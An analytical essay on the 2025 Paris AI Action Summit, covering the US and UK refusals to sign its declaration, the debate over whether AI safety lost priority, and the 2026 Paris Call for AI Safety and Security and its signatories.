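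Pieter Haeck reported that Vance left soon after his speech, before all the other leaders had spoken. The speakers who followed him were more conciliatory. Macron favoured less red tape but said, according to The Times, that people would reject AI if regulation did not give them reason to trust it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a large investment plan and posted that "Europe is open for AI and for business". POLITICO also noted that Elon Musk was not at the Grand Palais, although Macron had personally invited him.

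### Why the United States refused

Neither government immediately explained its refusal, according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Vance did not discuss the declaration in his speech. DW explained the US refusal by quoting his objections to regulation, and the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* also drew on the speech to understand it. Inferring the reason from the speech is not very strong evidence, because the declaration contained hardly any regulation for him to oppose.

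POLITICO, as quoted by heise online, reported more specifically that the obstacle was the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. The Times also reported that the Americans had opposed this language and pushed for its removal. Both words are in the declaration's title, so a small edit was unlikely to satisfy Washington. The change of administration fits this explanation. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) noted that the Biden administration had contributed to the text, and its sources were already predicting on 10 February that Trump's officials would not sign. The wording is the best-supported reason for the American refusal, though the evidence comes from press reports, not an official statement.

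### Was Britain following Washington?

Downing Street eventually gave reasons. The prime minister's spokesman said that Britain "agreed with much of the leaders' declaration", but that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, so it probably did not share the American objection to the word "sustainable". In The Week's *The AI arms race*, a summary of an article by Haeck attributes both refusals to the words "open" and "inclusive", which conflates the two governments' positions.

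The British criticism of the text was fair. A declaration that does not mention weapons or cyberattacks offers little on national security, and its passage on governance mostly refers to work elsewhere. Even thezvi, who thought the summit was a disaster for safety, agreed with Britain's reasons for refusing. A footnote in the Council's copy weakens the complaint about security, because it limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had hosted or co-hosted both of those. But governments at Bletchley and Seoul still discussed malicious use of AI by people outside the military, so Britain could reasonably object to its absence from the Paris text.

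Many observers suspected another motive for Britain's refusal. The Times wrote that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington, and the Oxford commentary attributed the decision partly to "strategic alignment with the US". heise online mentioned reports that London saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to say what in the text the government disagreed with. Worldcrunch concluded that nobody seemed to know why Britain had refused.

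When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the spokesman replied that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe, since Axios had reported the likely American refusal the day before. A better argument that Britain acted independently is that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had promised on the Monday to keep the country's online safety rules and to introduce mandatory AI testing that would cover American companies. A government anxious to please Washington would probably not have made that promise that week. But the promise required no immediate action, and there is still no law obliging companies to hand over their models to the British institute.

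The two explanations are compatible, and Bradley had given both a week earlier, when he told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on government testing and that Britain should "strongly consider" refusing if the Americans did. Britain probably had real objections but would have signed if Washington had. The declaration was not binding, the government agreed with much of it, and refusing alone would have offended France for very little gain.

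## Did AI safety lose its priority?

In the days after the Paris summit, POLITICO published two pieces arguing that governments had moved on from AI safety. One was Pieter Haeck's article for the European edition. According to The Week, which quoted and summarised the article, Haeck recalled that leaders at Bletchley Park had worried mainly about whether AI could "make humanity extinct". He noted that the Paris declaration "mentioned safety only three times" and that politicians in Paris were promising to cut red tape, invest and innovate.

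The other was *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025), the issue of Digital Future Daily that carried the Virkkunen interview. POLITICO wrote that the major powers were diverging "both from one another, and from the original mission of the summits". Citing Haeck, Bristow and Herrero, it added that Macron, von der Leyen, Kyle and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, cared much more about winning the global AI race than about human extinction. It also suggested that other countries "may be coming around to the American way of doing things".

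POLITICO claimed both that the Paris summit gave safety less attention than Bletchley had and that governments had moved their priorities closer to Washington's. A summit's agenda can change without governments changing their policies, and the evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

Most reporters in Paris noticed the change of mood. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) likened the event to TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference. MLex wrote that even the declaration's "modest mention of safety" had "ended up watered down". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that attention had moved "almost exclusively, to competition", though it said safety was still discussed. The New York Times' *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) attributed some of the change to the AI industry, which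 had realised that it is easier to excite policymakers about progress if they don't fear it will kill them.

POLITICO stood out for Haeck's word count and for suggesting that other countries were moving towards the American position. Axios paid more attention to people with other worries, such as Christy Hoffman of the union federation UNI Global Union, who said that an inclusive transition to AI was "far from guaranteed". All these reporters described the same two days, so their agreement is good evidence about the mood at the Grand Palais but much weaker evidence about government policy.

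### What happened to safety on the programme

The change of name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" is poor evidence that safety lost its priority. The hosts in Seoul had already dropped "safety" from the title, yet companies made their most detailed safety promises at that summit.

The programme is better evidence. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a consultancy's account, lists safety as one of five tracks. Even that overstates its place, because the organisers called the track "trust in AI", which covers much more than severe risks. DGA Group also reports that the organisers removed the AI safety panels from the official programme at the last minute.

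They treated the International AI Safety Report in much the same way. Governments had commissioned this scientific assessment at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio led it. An earlier version had been one of the main products of the Seoul summit, and the final version was ready for Paris. DGA Group reported that the organisers moved a panel on its findings to a side event, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI said the discussion took place in a back room. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* recorded that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). It also described the scientists' work as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". The summit's declaration does not mention the safety report.

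This is the most convincing support for POLITICO's account. Governments had asked for an assessment of the dangers, but when the scientists delivered it, the hosts left it out of the main hall. However, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reported progress at the Paris side events in technical and governance research on managing AI risks, even as political momentum faded.

However, the programme mostly reflects the views of the hosts, and the French government had held those views for some time. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described seven months before the summit, France had signed the Bletchley Declaration but resisted the focus on frontier risks. It had also almost stopped the AI Act from passing by trying to weaken the new restrictions on powerful systems. The American and British governments were then pushing hardest for attention to frontier risks. It is therefore more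 accurate to say that Washington had moved closer to Paris by February 2025 than that Macron was "coming around to the American way of doing things".

### Counting the word "safety"

Haeck's count of three is nearly right. The word "safety" appears four times in the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, but Haeck may not have counted its use in the name of the Bletchley summit. The adjective "safe" appears twice, both times in long lists of qualities that AI should have.

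The count is weak evidence, though. The same text contains "innovation" three times and "sustainable" six times. By word count, the signatories cared slightly more about safety than innovation, the opposite of what Haeck concluded.

The signatories used the word "safety" four times in the declaration, never as part of a promise to do anything about dangerous models. One use is in a list of a dozen or so subjects for "global reflection" on governance, one is in the industry phrase "Trust and Safety", and two are in a sentence praising the earlier summits. Torchio likewise found "no substantial commitments to AI safety" in the declaration, and called this telling because the finished International AI Safety Report was already available. Haeck was right about the text, but the way the signatories used the word supports him better than his number does.

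### The four leaders

POLITICO's claim about the leaders is partly true of Macron. He announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and called for Europe to "simplify" its rules. But eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* highlights another of his remarks, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." He presented regulation as a condition for growth, which differs from Vance's position and from that of someone mainly worried about catastrophe.

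Von der Leyen and Modi are similar cases. POLITICO quoted von der Leyen's line about Europe being open for business. *Navigating New Frontiers* (Murugesan, 2025) reports that she also spoke about public trust in AI. Modi talked about balancing risk management with innovation. Politicians say such things at most technology conferences, so these remarks are not strong evidence of concern, but they do show that neither leader had adopted the American line that governments should stop worrying about risk.

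Kyle fits the claim worst. The newsletter names him but doesn't quote him, and he promised mandatory AI testing that week, which is evidence against the claim. The evidence about his government was stronger. eWeek pointed out that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had skipped the Paris summit and that his AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month earlier, scarcely mentioned safety.

POLITICO also chose a very demanding standard, since few politicians have ever worried more about extinction than about economic growth. The governments at Bletchley did not use the word "extinction" in their declaration, and Donelan's remark on the eve of that summit about missing out on AI's opportunities expressed almost exactly the attitude that Axios found new in Paris. Leaders did talk less about severe risks in 2025 than in 2023, but POLITICO exaggerated the change by making Bletchley sound more single-minded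 than it was.

### Refusing to sign a weak text

Digital Future Daily opened with the American and British refusals to sign the declaration, and presented them as part of the break with the summits' original mission. The refusals are poor evidence of that break because the declaration contained no real safety commitments, so refusing to sign it was not a rejection of safety.

Britain's refusal to sign may even count against POLITICO's argument. Britain had complained that the declaration did not deal properly with national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* said that the refusal, together with continued British funding for AI governance work, could be read as "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". That reading is charitable, given how closely the decision matched Washington's, but it takes the government's stated reasons seriously. For the United States, Vance's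 speech is far better evidence of a shift away from safety than the missing signature.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) notes the change and expresses regret that safety had been demoted. The timing made the change look like further evidence that safety had become less of a priority.

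The institute kept its work on the most extreme risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech. The government's 2023 definition of safety had included social harm, so people who cared most about that had reason to be disappointed. But judged by the main concerns at Bletchley, the change made the institute more focused on safety.

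The institute's later partnerships fit this interpretation. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on frontier AI risks, and possibly exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. A month later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing methods for testing AI and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. Their agreement, Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also covers computing infrastructure and military uses of AI, and is not legally binding. So the British government was still working on safety, but now alongside industrial and defence policy.

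### Regret and relief

Bengio thought the Paris summit had been a serious mistake. He warned that the major risks of AI were close enough to require "world leaders to take them much more seriously", a comment DGA Group linked to the summit's emphasis on opportunity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also warned in Paris about existential risk. Torchio blamed the race between the United States and China for a "dramatic acceleration and shift away from AI safety". On this view, competition makes each government less willing to slow down just as the systems are becoming more dangerous.

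Max Tegmark had been complaining since before the Paris summit. In Seoul, he made accusations against technology companies about the same period that POLITICO later described as sharply focused on safety. If he was right, the decline in safety's priority began before Trump returned to office and before the French took over the summits.

Other scholars were pleased. John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green, in the University of Oxford commentary, called the declaration "a welcome shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric", which they associated with existential threats. They preferred a text that reflected more widely shared concerns about the effects of AI, but still considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. MacCarthy (2025) also welcomed the shift in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. He thought the press had focused too much on innovation's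 supposed triumph over regulation and had missed the more lasting result. eTrade for all argued that the declaration shifted attention from long-term to short-term risks.

So people who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that the summit had moved away from catastrophic risk, which supports POLITICO's account of Paris. But that account leaves out that Tasioulas and his colleagues wanted governments to worry about different harms, not to worry less about harm or regulate less. Winning the AI race was only one of the things that replaced safety in Paris, and the declaration covers inclusion, work and energy much more than competition between countries.

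The central question in this dispute is whether attention to catastrophic risk takes attention away from present harms. At a two-day summit it probably does, because time on the main stage is limited. Governments face this trade-off much less, because they can employ one group to test whether models could help make biological weapons and another to enforce discrimination law.

### Did the shift last?

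That same week, Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI forecasting, agreed in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the "vibes" had shifted since Bletchley but expected that they "will shift again". He warned that people might overcorrect because the latest summit was freshest in their minds.

"Safety" did not return to the title of the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. But by the summer heads of government were again talking about control of the most advanced systems. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, Macron urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating them, Newsday (2026) reported. Sam Altman asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails and said companies should not be left to handle safety alone. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced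 AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to agree France's own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He said AI posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). His envoy had spoken of "exaggerated fears" at the opening of the 2025 summit.

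Government.nl published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of increasingly autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

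Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They did not say when they would use these mechanisms, whereas in Seoul companies had promised to stop "in the extreme". The developers also acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from models, but did not promise any particular response.

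Apart from its title, the Call uses the word "safety" four times, once in the name of an earlier agreement. The 2025 declaration also uses it four times. But the Call directly addresses nearly every danger the declaration left out, which is a good reason not to judge either document by counting words.

The Call is weaker as a set of obligations. The promise to support independent testing applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. Signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country that has none. The French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Governments had hoped to propose such limits before the first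 Paris summit, 21 months earlier.

### Who signed the 2026 Call

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the Call remained open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments.

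Britain signed the new text even though the United States did not. In 2025 many people had suspected that Britain refused to sign only to please Washington. The new text met Britain's old complaint about national security, so its signature makes its earlier objections more believable. The evidence is not conclusive, since Andy Burnham had by then become prime minister. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Burnham stressed the risks of AI and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. He also said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027.

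Neither the United States nor China signed the Call, and nor did Google or Meta, which is a serious gap. The United States stayed out although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, and China had signed the 2025 declaration along with 57 other states. Even on the longer list, only nine states signed the Call. Other governments were not necessarily indifferent to the danger, since leaders from more than twenty countries had backed September's appeal for human oversight. But because the United States and China did not sign, POLITICO's pessimism about the major powers has held up better than its claim about Europe.

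Macron also still wanted Europe to compete in AI. On 2 December the French presidency published another appeal, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), this time about competitiveness. The next day, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he wanted more public and private money for AI so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models. Within a month he had campaigned for both safety and faster investment, which POLITICO had treated as competing aims in 2025.
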